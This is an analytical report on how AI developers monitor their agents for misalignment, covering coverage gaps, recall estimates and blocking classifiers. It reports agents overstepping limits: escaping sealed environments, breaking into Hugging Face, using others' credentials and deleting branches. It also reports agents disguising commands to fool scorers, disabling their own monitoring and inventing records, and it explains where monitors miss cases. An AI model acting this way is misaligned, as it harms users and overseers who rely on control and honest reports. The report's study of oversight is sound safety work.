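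Over five months, OpenAI monitored tens of millions of sessions. No real conversation reached the top severity level, which the company reserves for rare cases such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 reached the moderate level, many of them from OpenAI staff testing the system. If there were 20 million sessions, that is about one moderate alert per 20,000.

Most of the misbehaviour came from agents that worked around a restriction to finish a job. Some disguised their commands or called another copy of the model to do what they were not allowed to do. Others tried to upload files to the public internet or to give the user instructions. OpenAI had not detected any sabotage, scheming or sandbagging in real work.

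In one case, an agent met an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways to hide what it was doing before it settled on an approach that respected the limit. The monitor helped OpenAI find that the wording of its own developer prompt had encouraged the concealment. OpenAI changed the prompt, and similar incidents became less common but did not stop.

Motives are harder to establish than actions, even when the monitor has the full transcript. OpenAI concluded that its models were too eager to complete tasks and saw no sign of goals beyond the task, such as self-preservation. But in one session, an automated loop asked a model for the time hundreds of times, and the model began to reply with destructive commands addressed to whoever was asking. OpenAI thought this looked more like extreme confusion than a serious attempt at prompt injection, but a reader of OpenAI's post thought the model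 was trying to make the questions stop.

The main evidence on recall is that the monitor flagged every case that employees had reported through other channels. This standard is easy to meet, because employees report only what they notice. Suppose agents misbehaved 100 times, 30 times obviously and 70 times subtly, and employees reported only obvious cases. A monitor that caught all 30 obvious cases and 20 subtle ones would flag everything employees reported and still miss half the misbehaviour. The monitor also got a perfect score in a test in which an agent tried to sabotage code changes, but OpenAI says the test was easier than real use in several respects. It also acknowledged that it could not yet confidently measure how many cases the monitor missed in open-ended traffic.

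When a reader asked how the monitor would cope with attacks designed to evade it, OpenAI replied that a model would first have to think of such an attack, and its chain of thought would probably reveal the planning. This argument was reasonable for GPT-5.4 Thinking, which had very little control over its reasoning. It is much weaker for GPT-6 Astra, which has far more control and can work out more without writing anything down.

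The remaining 0.1% of traffic came mainly from custom or local setups. Out of 20 million sessions, that would be 20,000, and they would produce only one moderate alert if agents behaved the same way there as elsewhere. Agents may behave differently in these setups, since an engineer who builds one may be doing unusual work or giving the agent unusual access.

### A flagged case in the October system

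By October 2026, OpenAI had expanded this programme into a four-layer system. The expansion followed the July attack on Hugging Face, which began during internal evaluations that the misalignment monitors did not cover.

Suppose a model as capable as Astra has to repair a database without using the internet in an internal evaluation. It finds an employee's password in an old file and uses it to log in to a server outside the test.

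Activation probes check the model's internal activity first. If they score the login as suspicious, the case goes to a model-based reviewer. OpenAI also sends the reviewer a random 5% of the activity that the probes do not flag. Diario TI's *OpenAI: su monitoreo habría alertado 30 horas antes del caso Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company is still assessing whether the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misalignment.

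The random sample does little to raise recall. If the probes catch 90% of cases, adding 5% of the remainder brings the total to only 90.5%. Its main value is as a check on the probes. If they missed 14 cases, the chance that at least one would be in the sample is

1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 51%

and if they missed 59, the chance would be about 95%. Each missed case in the sample represents about 20 in the traffic as a whole, so OpenAI can estimate how many the probes are missing. However, the estimate counts only misbehaviour that the reviewer recognises, so it leaves out anything that both the probes and the reviewer would miss.

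The reviewer examines the agent's recent conversation, chain of thought and tool use for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate an evaluation. It has the context the agent had when it acted, so it can judge whether the agent had reason to know that the server was off limits. Here it would probably flag the login as unauthorised.

An investigative agent then looks into the case. The login might have been allowed, for example if the evaluation's designers had left the password for the model to use. The investigator can look up the purpose of the evaluation and read transcripts from earlier stages of the work that the agent has since summarised. It can also write and run code in an isolated environment to examine the evidence, according to NDTV Profit.

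OpenAI runs two kinds of investigator. Security investigators look for incidents that may need intervention, such as an agent that has left its sandbox. Alignment investigators look for behaviour worth studying even if it poses no immediate danger. If the evaluation's firewall had stopped the login, the security team might have had nothing to contain, but the alignment team would still have wanted to know that the model had tried to log in.

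For sensitive work, including evaluations, a further automated investigation compares the transcript with network logs, other system records and past incidents. In this case, the logs would show whether the connection succeeded and what data passed through it. The agent did not write the logs, so they can show that its own account is wrong. But the comparison happens only after an earlier layer flags something suspicious, so if the reviewer passes the login as harmless, the system never checks it against the logs.

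In the last step, the security investigator decides whether to alert a person. When paging is on, high-priority alerts usually reach the security and training teams within 15 minutes of the initial alert. The responders review the evidence, examine the affected systems and try to contain the damage. Some critical alerts also pause the affected work automatically.

### Where the coverage is thinner

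For models at least as capable as Astra, OpenAI monitors every reinforcement learning run, every evaluation and every environment in which the model runs with tools. For models it ranks below Astra but above GPT-5.5 Thinking, it monitors most of this work. It also monitors all internal traffic from Codex, its coding agent.

The system does not treat all this traffic alike:

| Internal traffic | Checked by probes first | Compared with system logs if flagged | When an alert can page someone |
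|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier reinforcement learning | No | Yes | At any hour |
| Internal Codex | No | Yes | Never |
| Evaluations | Yes | Yes | Working hours |

Frontier training and internal Codex traffic go straight to the model-based reviewer, which NDTV Profit attributes to the sensitivity of the probes. Skipping the probes uses more computing power, but the reviewer then sees cases that a probe might have wrongly filtered out.

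The reviewer checks this traffic each time a turn finishes or an agent condenses its history to free up space. Because a turn can last a long time, OpenAI is also moving towards a check at least every 30 minutes. If an agent in a training run misbehaved just after one check, the next might come half an hour later, and a person might not receive the alert for another 15 minutes. That would still be much faster than waiting to review the session until it ends, which could take many hours.

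Diario TI reports that false alarms are too frequent for OpenAI to keep alerts on around the clock for all its traffic. Only alerts from frontier training can page someone at night. A serious alert from an evaluation at 6.30 on a Friday evening could wait more than 62 hours if nobody was on duty until nine on Monday morning. OpenAI is working on a safeguard that would pause the activity if nobody dismissed a critical alert within 30 minutes. Until that works everywhere, having someone available to respond matters more than how fast the monitor is.

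Paging is off for internal Codex traffic, which is surprising because these agents do practical work with access to company systems. The volume of traffic may explain this. The March figures cover 20 million sessions over five months, so a false-positive rate of 0.01% would have produced 2,000 false alarms, or about 13 a day. The investigators still examine suspicious Codex sessions, and people can read their findings later.

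In training, a flag does not change the model's reward, and the flagged sample stays in the training data. Monitoring runs separately from training, so a run does not have to wait for investigations to finish. But OpenAI says in a December 2026 post on how it measures alignment that it tracks flags during a run to spot new kinds of misbehaviour, and uses them when deciding whether to continue, change or pause the run.

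### How OpenAI tests the system

OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts. It also audits current internal traffic and has red teams try to defeat the system, according to the outline of OpenAI's October post. These tests can measure recall on the cases they include, which the March programme's comparison with employee reports could not do.

In one comparison, monitors built from GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than those built from its sister models Terra and Luna. OpenAI acknowledges that part of this advantage came from tuning the monitoring prompt for Sol. Diario TI notes that OpenAI did not publish the detection rates, so outsiders do not know what share of the test cases the best monitor caught.

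The tuning of the prompt suggests that Sol is also the main reviewer in daily use. If so, a weaker model is now monitoring Astra, whereas in March OpenAI preferred to use its most powerful models as monitors. In OpenAI's own tests, full-context monitors built from Sol did worse on Astra than on Sol, so the most useful figures the company could add would be Sol's recall when monitoring Astra.

### When customers use the watched model

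OpenAI also runs a version of the system on customers' use of its most capable models. This version covers work with tools by models that pass the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for dangerous capabilities. Astra was the first model to pass that threshold.

Where the product supports it, this version pauses the conversation and gives the user information to review. A business can also have alerts sent to its own security team. Flagged cases do not routinely go to OpenAI's staff. Relying on the user is sensible when the agent has gone against the user's wishes, because the user knows the task and has a reason to stop the damage. But many users may not be able to judge a technical warning. A person who asked an agent to tidy a website, for example, might not understand an alert about a change to its server's access rules, and might tell the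 agent to continue.

Coverage also depends on which programming interface a customer uses. OpenAI monitors requests with tools sent through its Responses interface but not those sent through the older Chat Completions interface. OpenAI also honours agreements with some customers not to keep their data, which can leave the monitor with less context. It might receive the command that deletes a folder, but not the user's message from an hour earlier asking for the deletion.

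These limits protect customers' privacy, but they mean OpenAI learns less from external use than from its own. Staff can change a prompt or a safeguard in response to an internal case, but if a customer simply closes a warning, OpenAI may not find out whether the alarm was correct.

### What other developers have disclosed

Anthropic keeps a log of incidents involving its own agents and has published some examples. In March 2026, it described an agent that deleted branches of a shared code project after misreading an instruction, one that uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster, and one that tried to alter a live database. Anthropic attributed all three to models that were too eager to finish the task.

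This agrees with OpenAI's findings from the same month, which is some evidence that the problem is not limited to one company's models. But Anthropic did not say how many sessions it examined to find these incidents, so the rates at the two companies can't be compared. Both companies might also find this kind of misbehaviour most often because it is the easiest to notice, since people usually complain when an agent deletes their work.

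Much less is public about how Google DeepMind and Meta monitor the agents their own staff use. A member of OpenAI's monitoring programme said in March that other laboratories, as far as he knew, had fewer resources, less coverage and less capable monitors. He was not a neutral judge, and outsiders have too little information to check his claim. OpenAI has argued that monitoring internal coding agents should become standard across the industry.

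### Reviewers that can refuse an action

All these systems can let a harmful step happen before anyone finds out, so developers also use blocking monitors. A blocking monitor has to decide in seconds, so its designers have to choose carefully what it reads and which actions it checks.

According to *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Zorz, 2026), OpenAI requires Auto-review for all internal use of Codex but makes it optional for customers. Auto-review approves or denies steps that would take Codex outside its sandbox. Staff therefore work with both kinds of monitor. Auto-review can block a risky step before it happens, and the layered system, which reviews actions afterwards, can find patterns that were not visible in any single request. The layered system also covers the many actions inside the sandbox that Auto-review does not review.

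In March 2026, Anthropic introduced a similar reviewer in auto mode, a setting for its coding agent, Claude Code. The agent normally asks the user before it runs commands or changes files. Anthropic found that users approved 93% of these requests, which suggests that many had stopped reading them closely. Some had switched the requests off. As a compromise, auto mode has a classifier decide in the user's place.

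The agent can read files and search without review, and it can edit files inside the project folder. Commands and other riskier actions go to the classifier, which is built from Claude Sonnet 4.6 and works in two stages. The first stage decides very quickly and is set to block uncertain cases. If it blocks an action, the second stage reasons about the case and makes the final decision. A separate probe checks for signs of prompt injection in the web pages, files and other material that the agent reads.

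The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's reasoning, its explanations or the results of its commands. Anthropic left out the agent's words so that the agent could not persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. It left out the results because an attacker might have planted instructions in them. OpenAI's layered system takes the opposite approach and has its reviewer read as much as possible.

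Experiments support each approach. Access to the agent's reasoning usually helped monitors in OpenAI's tests, but it made GPT-6.2 Astra a worse monitor in the UK AI Security Institute's simulation. Anthropic's choice is safer if the agent's reasoning tends to make bad actions sound justified, but the classifier can lack information it needs. For example, an agent may check that it created a code branch before trying to delete it, but the classifier would not see the result of that check.

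Anthropic published error rates for this design:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions from internal use | The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% |
| 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions | The classifier missed 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | The classifier missed 5.7% |

The first stage alone would have blocked 8.5% of the real actions, so the second stage removes about 19 in 20 false alarms. The remaining false-positive rate of 0.4% is low enough for practical use, but in a session with 200 reviewed actions it would still give about a 55% chance of at least one wrong refusal. After a refusal, the session continues and the agent tries to find a safer way. The system turns to the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in total.

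The 17% figure is the most relevant to misalignment because it comes from real agent actions. It is also the least certain, because with only 52 cases the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. Anthropic says many of the misses occurred because the classifier found something that looked like the user's consent and did not check whether it covered the whole action. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" some branches may mean only the ones the agent created.

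Whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on the alternative. If a user had switched off all permission requests, the classifier would stop about five in six such actions. Auto mode could be less safe for someone who read every request carefully. That user might also catch the time-zone agent's edit to its test file, which auto mode, like Codex's sandbox, would let through unreviewed.

In December 2025, Google described a monitor for the AI agent in its Chrome browser. The agent can carry out tasks on websites, such as filling a shopping basket, so it constantly reads text written by strangers. One model plans the next action, and a separate model built with Gemini, called the User Alignment Critic, checks whether the action serves the user's goal and can veto it. The critic receives a description of the proposed action but no raw web content, so a malicious page can't give it instructions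 directly. After a veto, the planner receives feedback and tries again. If it keeps failing, it can hand control back to the user.

Suppose a user asks the agent to find a cheap flight, and a page contains hidden instructions to open the user's email. The critic could easily reject this action, because reading email has nothing to do with finding a flight. But if the hidden text led the agent to choose a more expensive ticket, the action would be a click on a flight, which fits the goal. The critic would need the other prices to detect a problem. Google partly covers such cases by making the agent ask the user before it completes a purchase. It also limits which websites the agent can use in a task. Google's description did not include the critic's miss rate or false-positive rate.

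Some of these reviewers come from outside the companies that build the agents. Apollo Research, for example, has developed Watcher, which other companies can use to monitor their coding agents. Watcher could be more independent than a developer's own monitor, unless it runs on the same model family as the agent.

### Reading the records

Suppose a monitor caught only 10% of the most serious misbehaviour. If there had been 28 such cases during the five months of OpenAI's first programme, the chance that the monitor would have flagged none of them is

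0.9²⁸ ≈ 5%

Even a poor monitor's record of no alerts therefore makes a large number of serious cases unlikely, as long as the monitor is equally likely to catch each case. That assumption is doubtful. If the monitor always missed one kind of misbehaviour, its record would look the same whether there had been 28 cases of that kind or 2,800.

Changes in the number of alerts are also hard to interpret, because people give agents different work over time. Suppose an agent oversteps its instructions in one in 1,000 sessions that involve company infrastructure, but in only one in 100,000 sessions spent editing documents. If infrastructure work rises from 10% to 30% of sessions, the overall rate nearly triples, from 11 to 31 in every 100,000, even though the agent behaves as it did before. Comparing companies is difficult too, because a company with more alerts might have worse models, riskier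 work, a better monitor or a lower threshold for raising an alert.

OpenAI compared Astra and Sol on the same past coding tasks, which avoids this problem. However, a capable agent may notice inconsistencies in the simulated tools and realise it is being tested.

When a safeguard blocks an agent's action, developers can't see what the agent would have done next. If Auto-review refuses a request, for example, the record shows only that the agent tried to take the step. OpenAI lists this among the limits of its production data and also notes that its internal traffic reflects the habits of its own researchers. An agent that rarely misbehaves for a machine-learning engineer might misbehave more often for an accountant, who gives it different tools and is less likely to notice when something goes wrong.

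Published cases are not a representative sample either. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, from September 2026, came with six reports of unexpected or worrying behaviour from the previous six months. In one case that OpenAI has disclosed, an agent disabled security alerts because it interpreted a user's request not to send chat messages as covering the alerts too. Such reports are useful because they describe real failures in enough detail for outsiders to question the company's interpretation. But OpenAI chooses which cases to publish, so the number of reports does not show how often misbehaviour happens.

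OpenAI also uses auditor agents to find failures too rare to turn up in ordinary work. These agents change a model's task or surroundings, watch how it responds and adapt their next attempt. They have found models that used other people's credentials, removed checks that blocked them, and invented records to replace lost data without telling the user. An audit can show that a model is capable of such behaviour and whether a monitor would catch it, but not how often it happens in practice, because the auditor searches for the conditions that produce it.

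Production records can in turn correct a mistaken conclusion from a test. In a recent OpenAI study, models that often reasoned about the evaluation itself respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Researchers often worry about the reverse, that models behave better when they suspect they are being evaluated. One possible explanation for the result is that the models had misjudged what the test was for. Models that did better in the test still tended to do better in real use, so the test was useful for ranking them, but it would have overstated how often they ignored warnings there.

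## Incident reports and outside reviews

Incidents discovered by other means can show what a monitor missed, which its own records can't. Since July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed several cases in which their agents broke into real computer systems during tests. The companies' accounts help establish which monitors were running, how long the break-ins went unnoticed, and what staff did with the alerts.

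### The alerts before the July attack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack software. Agents that were supposed to work alone in sealed environments reached the internet and began to cooperate. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, later examined the agents' behaviour with help from Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and about 700 of them joined the attack.

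At the time of the attack, OpenAI used chain-of-thought monitors on many of its training runs and on most internal coding work. But the company acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that these monitors "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". The attack therefore exposed a gap in the monitors' coverage but provides no evidence about their recall.

OpenAI had switched off some safeguards in these tests so that the results would reflect the models' full abilities. That justifies removing a filter that blocks dangerous actions, but a monitor that only watches would not have lowered the scores. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company had focused its monitoring on internal coding rather than research work.

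OpenAI staff received warnings before the attack. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, two weeks before the attack, a cybersecurity tool raised an alert about suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to the evaluation and the message board, but Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. After another alert on 5 July, OpenAI took the affected service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents had set up a new message board.

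The alert that finally exposed the agents also came from the cybersecurity tool, on 19 July. Hugging Face had announced the break-in three days earlier, and OpenAI had asked it, as a customer, whether OpenAI's data was safe. OpenAI connected the alert to the break-in on 20 July.

The decision of 27 June is easier to understand given the evidence the responders had. The tool had detected odd network traffic during a hacking test, so the traffic could have had an innocent explanation. A monitor that read the agents' reasoning would have given them better evidence. During the July attack, for example, one agent wrote that what it was doing was "arguably unauthorized". Somebody would still have had to decide that such evidence was serious enough to interrupt an important test.

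Under the 30-minute rule that OpenAI announced in August, doubt about a severe alert leads to a pause. In June, the evaluation continued because nobody saw a need to stop it. OpenAI is also setting clearer rules on which teams must respond and who may stop a run. Employees made the observation in May, and the company now has a formal process for staff to flag possible misalignment, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected or unauthorised AI behaviour*.

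### What a replay can show

OpenAI later ran its new monitors on the recorded activity from July. The Tribune reports that in this replay the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped, and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI believes this would have given its staff enough time to intervene before the agents reached outside services.

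The result is believable because the agents acted over several days and wrote openly about what they were doing. In a separate preliminary test on recorded sessions from the incident, OpenAI's Auto-review system would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each session. The replay is good evidence that the monitors can recognise this kind of misbehaviour when they are switched on, though weaker evidence than a live test.

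When OpenAI searched its old records after the attack, it knew what to look for and used what it had learned to improve its monitor's recall for the same kinds of behaviour. The new system also came out of the response to this incident, so its success on the July recordings may be weak evidence of how well it would work on an incident that unfolds differently.

A replay also can't show how agents would react to a monitor. In a live incident, they might notice that someone had cut off their access and try something else, or they might behave differently from the start if they knew a monitor was watching. The July agents believed that an automatic scorer would read their transcripts, and METR found small disguised passages in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its monitors read. But the agents were trying to fool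 a scorer, and they might have acted differently if they had been trying to fool a monitor.

The replay covers only a case that went badly wrong, so it doesn't measure false alarms. METR says that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments. If 20,000 of them had done nothing improper and the monitor had wrongly flagged 0.5% of those, the responders would have had 100 false alarms, in a test where nearly every agent was trying to break into something on OpenAI's instructions.

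A replay also doesn't test the people who receive the alert. Alerts from evaluations page staff only during working hours, so if one were raised on a Friday evening, the whole 30-hour lead could pass before anyone read it. The July agents escaped midweek, when staff would probably have seen the alert in time. But given what happened on 27 June, they might not have stopped the test.

Diario TI points out that the replay is OpenAI's own reconstruction and that nobody has published an independent check. A more convincing test would stage an escape during a real evaluation, without warning the people on duty, and measure how long they take to stop it.

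### A live alert in September

In September, a model reached the internet during a training run from an environment that was supposed to be sealed. OpenAI's monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. Business Today reports that the team could investigate while the run was still under way. OpenAI then paused the training of its most advanced models for 11 days, resuming on 1 October.

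This is much better evidence than the replay because the monitor was running at the time, the incident was new to it, and the people who received the alert acted on it.

This was a single success under favourable conditions. It happened in frontier training, where alerts can page someone at any hour. An internet connection from a sealed environment is also an unusually clear violation, because the agent either connected or it didn't. Deliberately poor work on a safety experiment would be much harder to recognise. The public record also wouldn't show any escapes that the monitors missed.

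The 18-minute delay between the escape and the human review also limits what this kind of monitoring can do. In July, the agents took more than a day to reach Hugging Face's systems after their first escape, so such a delay would hardly have mattered. It might matter a great deal with an agent that already knew how to do the damage. OpenAI says it is working towards fully autonomous shutdown for severe cases, which would remove the human delay but make false alarms more disruptive.

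### When agents work on the monitors

In October, OpenAI reported that two of its agents had weakened the monitoring around them during routine coding work. It did not class either incident among its most severe. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents weakened internal monitoring system* reports that the company is making it harder for models to disable monitoring. It is also testing whether its models tend to avoid monitoring and look for ways to justify doing so. OpenAI says it does not "yet have a satisfying explanation for this behaviour".

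The right remedy depends partly on why the agents avoided oversight. If they misunderstood their instructions, tighter permissions and clearer rules should prevent most repeats. If the models have a general tendency to avoid oversight, they may respond to one blocked method by finding another. In either case, a developer would be wise to keep its monitors where its coding agents can't edit them. Otherwise, its coverage figures are less reassuring, because a session it counts as monitored may have lost its monitor halfway through.

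### Records that nobody had searched

Anthropic's disclosures also show how easily a company can lose track of what its monitoring covers. On 30 July, Anthropic announced that Claude models had gained access to real outside systems in three incidents during cybersecurity evaluations. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

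Anthropic found these incidents by scanning about 141,000 old transcripts in which it thought Claude might have had internet access, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026). To disclose the incidents quickly, it relied on AI agents for the search, and they missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Anthropic discovered this in August, when it was assembling records to share with METR. The missed set contained a fourth incident, which involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 and had happened in January, about seven months earlier.

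Nobody at Anthropic was looking for a fourth incident when staff came across the missing transcripts. The transcripts might have stayed unread for longer if METR, an outside organization, had not requested the data.

Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. It first checked them for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed 9.2 million (about 2%) to Claude for review. This search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

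That is reassuring about the number of such incidents, although finding four out of four is only weak evidence of the search's recall. A search that caught 70% of incidents would find all four about 24% of the time, and one that caught half would find them all about 6% of the time. When Anthropic designed the search, it also already knew what the four incidents looked like. Because the first stage kept only transcripts with signs of internet access, the search could not have found misbehaviour that stayed inside the company's own systems.

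All four incidents happened in evaluations built by the same outside partner, so they may reflect one faulty setup more than Anthropic's monitoring in general. But in both these incidents and the July attack on Hugging Face, a developer removed safeguards to measure what its models could do, assumed that the environment was sealed, and did not notice promptly when it wasn't.

Outside testers have had the same problem. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) examines an incident in the institute's own cybersecurity tests in July, when models took unsanctioned actions against real people unconnected to the evaluation. The institute has since worked on its sandboxes and monitoring. Anthropic, whose Mythos 5 model was responsible for the most severe case, analyzed the incident separately.

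Outsiders are sometimes the first to notice an incident. Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI systems, reported in September that agents had made crude attempts to hack a Canadian government website on 28 May and 9 June. The attempts apparently failed. Broadband Breakfast's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) says that Transluce could not confidently link them to OpenAI, though they resembled activity it had attributed to the company's agents. If they did come from a company's agents, nearly four months passed before an outside lab made them public.

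### What METR and Redwood Research could check

Outsiders had unusually good access to information about the July attack. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' full chains of thought, along with more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had posted. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it values at about $400,000.

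OpenAI described the search for answers online as a primary driver of the incident, but METR concluded that the attack on Hugging Face seemed to be mainly an attempt to learn how the automatic scorer worked. This difference matters for monitor design because an agent investigating its scorer may behave differently from one looking for stolen answers. METR also confirmed that agents joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their tasks.

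The investigation did not cover OpenAI's monitoring. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the researchers to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July. METR says the formal scope began on 26 June, though nearly all the transcripts it reviewed date from 7 July or later. The scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation, and its plans to prevent a repeat. The researchers did not see OpenAI's report before publication or check its claims. Their work therefore can't confirm how the company handled the early alerts, or whether the new monitors would have worked.

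OpenAI could also remove any information that was not already public, and it allowed METR to quote only 30 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. METR says it noted in the report every other redaction that was important to its conclusions. The researchers knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again. They say this affected some of their judgment calls, but they stand by their conclusions.

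The three reviewers had six days to analyze more than a thousand extremely long transcripts. This was more than they could read, so they left much of the analysis to what METR calls "often-unreliable AI agents". Companies use AI monitors because they face the same problem. An outside review of this size is therefore partly AI monitoring too, with similar doubts about what it missed.

*Are we existentially threatened by the type of AI*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, notes that nobody knows whether a copy of the model behind the attack would have reported it or helped to hide it. The answer matters for choosing a monitor. The essay suggests that the behaviour roughly fits a model that aims only for a high score, and that such a model would probably report others if that was its task. The agents' own conduct provides a little evidence. OpenAI found that some refused to take part because they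 thought the attack was unethical, and that some acted to stop a transfer of private data. Copies of the same model evidently don't always support one another, but refusing to join an attack is not the same as reporting it. Researchers could test this by giving the July transcripts to a copy of the model and asking it to act as the monitor.

### Five figures that would help outsiders

A study from the 2026 winter fellowship at GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only companies that had published anything about after-the-fact monitoring of their own agents. It also found that outsiders could not judge from what they had published how well either company's monitoring worked.

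Both companies test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are made-up transcripts of an agent doing something harmful. Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag these transcripts, but later filters may discard some of them before a person sees them. The study recommends that companies disclose five things:

- the share of model outputs that they monitor, for each type of use;
- the share of synthetic attacks that the whole system sends to a human reviewer;
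- the share of those that the reviewer escalates;
- the time between an attack and its detection;
- how closely the synthetic attacks resemble what a real misaligned model might do.

The first three matter because a failure at any stage is enough to let an attack through. Roughly, the chance that a real attack leads to a response is

coverage × share sent to review × share escalated

Suppose a company monitors 95% of its agents' work and its monitor flags 98% of test attacks. Later filters discard some of those flags, so only 80% of the test attacks reach a person, and reviewers escalate 70% of those. The company could truthfully advertise a 98% detection rate, but the chance that an attack gets a response would be about 53%.

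The July attack involved two failures that a monitor's detection rate on test attacks would not have revealed. OpenAI's misalignment monitors did not cover the evaluation at all, and although the 27 June alert reached people, they did not stop the test.

OpenAI has since published more about coverage than about accuracy, and it has not disclosed what share of alerts its reviewers escalate. The time lag was 15 minutes for the September escape, about eight days for the attack on Hugging Face, measured from its start to the alert that exposed it, and about seven months for Anthropic's January incident. These figures include only incidents that were eventually found, so the typical delay could be longer.

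Realism is the hardest of the five to report as a number. OpenAI now uses recorded incidents in its tests, which makes them more realistic, but these incidents represent only the kinds of misbehaviour that have already been discovered. A company could let outsiders write some of the test attacks without telling the people who run the monitor what to expect. That would also make the other figures harder to game.

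### Evaluators inside the companies

OpenAI and Anthropic have committed to embedded evaluators, outside experts who would work inside a company and examine its safety practices. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic intends to give them access comparable to an employee's. The evaluators could observe training, talk to staff and study how the company builds and deploys its models.

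This kind of access could be more valuable for assessing monitoring than a report on a single incident. An evaluator on site every day could read the alerts that staff dismissed, find work that no monitor covers, and check whether anyone is available to answer a page at night. METR had enough time in its six days at OpenAI to study one attack, but not to learn how the company operates in a normal week.

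There is a dispute over who should serve as an embedded evaluator. Anthropic chose Accenture, a large consulting firm, as its first, with Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Anthropic will pay for the work directly. The two companies already have a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the lab they assess. A firm that sells Claude to its clients has a reason not to publish evidence that Claude is badly monitored.

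Few organisations have enough qualified people to follow a frontier laboratory's work all year, and a large firm can probably provide them sooner than a non-profit can. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with non-profits, which would use their own funding. Even those pilots would not be fully independent, since METR felt pressure to protect its relationship with OpenAI despite taking no payment from it.

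Control over publication may matter more than who pays. The arrangements are voluntary, and Anthropic acknowledges that the standards for access, reporting and funding are not settled. The companies have considerable control over which risks outside evaluators investigate and what they can publish. METR was not paid for its assessment of Claude Opus 5.5 and approved the final text of its summary, but Anthropic could review and edit that summary first. An evaluator who is not allowed to disclose a gap in a company's monitoring can still help the company close it, but other outsiders would not learn about it.

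### Safety cases for monitored work

A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. AINews' *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents, revealing misalignment risks* reports that OpenAI described its March 2026 monitoring programme as an early pillar of a safety case for frontier systems.

In a safety case for a training run, a company might argue that monitors cover every step in which the model uses a tool, that they catch nearly all of a realistic set of test attacks, that someone can stop the run within 20 minutes, and that the model could not do unacceptable damage in that time. Each claim needs its own evidence. If the company had only replays to show that the monitors catch attacks, a reviewer could object before the run began.

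Requiring such a document before each training run or evaluation would probably have helped in July. Whoever wrote it would have had to state which monitors covered the evaluation, and none of the misalignment monitors did. They would also have had to justify assuming that the environment was sealed, and the team that saw an agent reach the internet in May could have contradicted that assumption.

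The claim about accuracy would be much harder to support. A developer has to estimate how well its monitor would catch a new model that may be more capable than any the monitor has faced. OpenAI's monitors did worse on Astra than on Sol, so a good result on one model does not guarantee a good result on the next. A safety case would also need an approver who is free to reject it, and a company under pressure to start an expensive run may not be the best judge of its own argument.

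### Treating symptoms

Some critics think this effort focuses on the wrong problem. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, made this objection in July 2026 in response to an OpenAI report on a different internal model, built to work on its own for very long periods. During limited, monitored use, staff found that the model sometimes got around restrictions to finish a task. They took it offline, wrote new tests based on what they saw, strengthened the model and its safeguards, and returned it to use under monitoring.

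Mowshowitz praised OpenAI for pausing the model and reporting the problem so openly. But he argued that if a model will get around its restrictions whenever that helps it finish a task, catching each attempt won't work in the medium or long term, because the attempts will get better. He accepted that using an incident to find the underlying problem can work, but said a developer that patches each new failure and carries on is "sitting on a time bomb". After the Hugging Face attack, he made a similar complaint in *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, writing that OpenAI treated the problem as mostly prosaic.

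One of OpenAI's results partly supports the objection. After the attack, the company built a test of how often a model would try to compromise computer systems outside its task. The rate could be more than 100 times lower when the model ran with the instructions and software that customers get. That is a very useful safeguard, but it did not change the model itself, whose tendency to attack other systems could reappear wherever somebody ran it without those instructions, as OpenAI had done in July.

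OpenAI presents monitoring as a supplement to alignment. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) calls the rapid detection and containment of misaligned actions "a second layer of defense" and says that these safeguards "cannot replace good alignment" as models become more capable. Another of Mowshowitz's articles, *Astra is hard to monitor*, quotes the Astra system card, which calls the model's underlying alignment "the main lever" for avoiding harm and says that monitoring mainly makes misbehaviour more visible and adds a further layer of protection. Mowshowitz calls these statements excellent but thinks OpenAI plays down how much monitorability it has lost.

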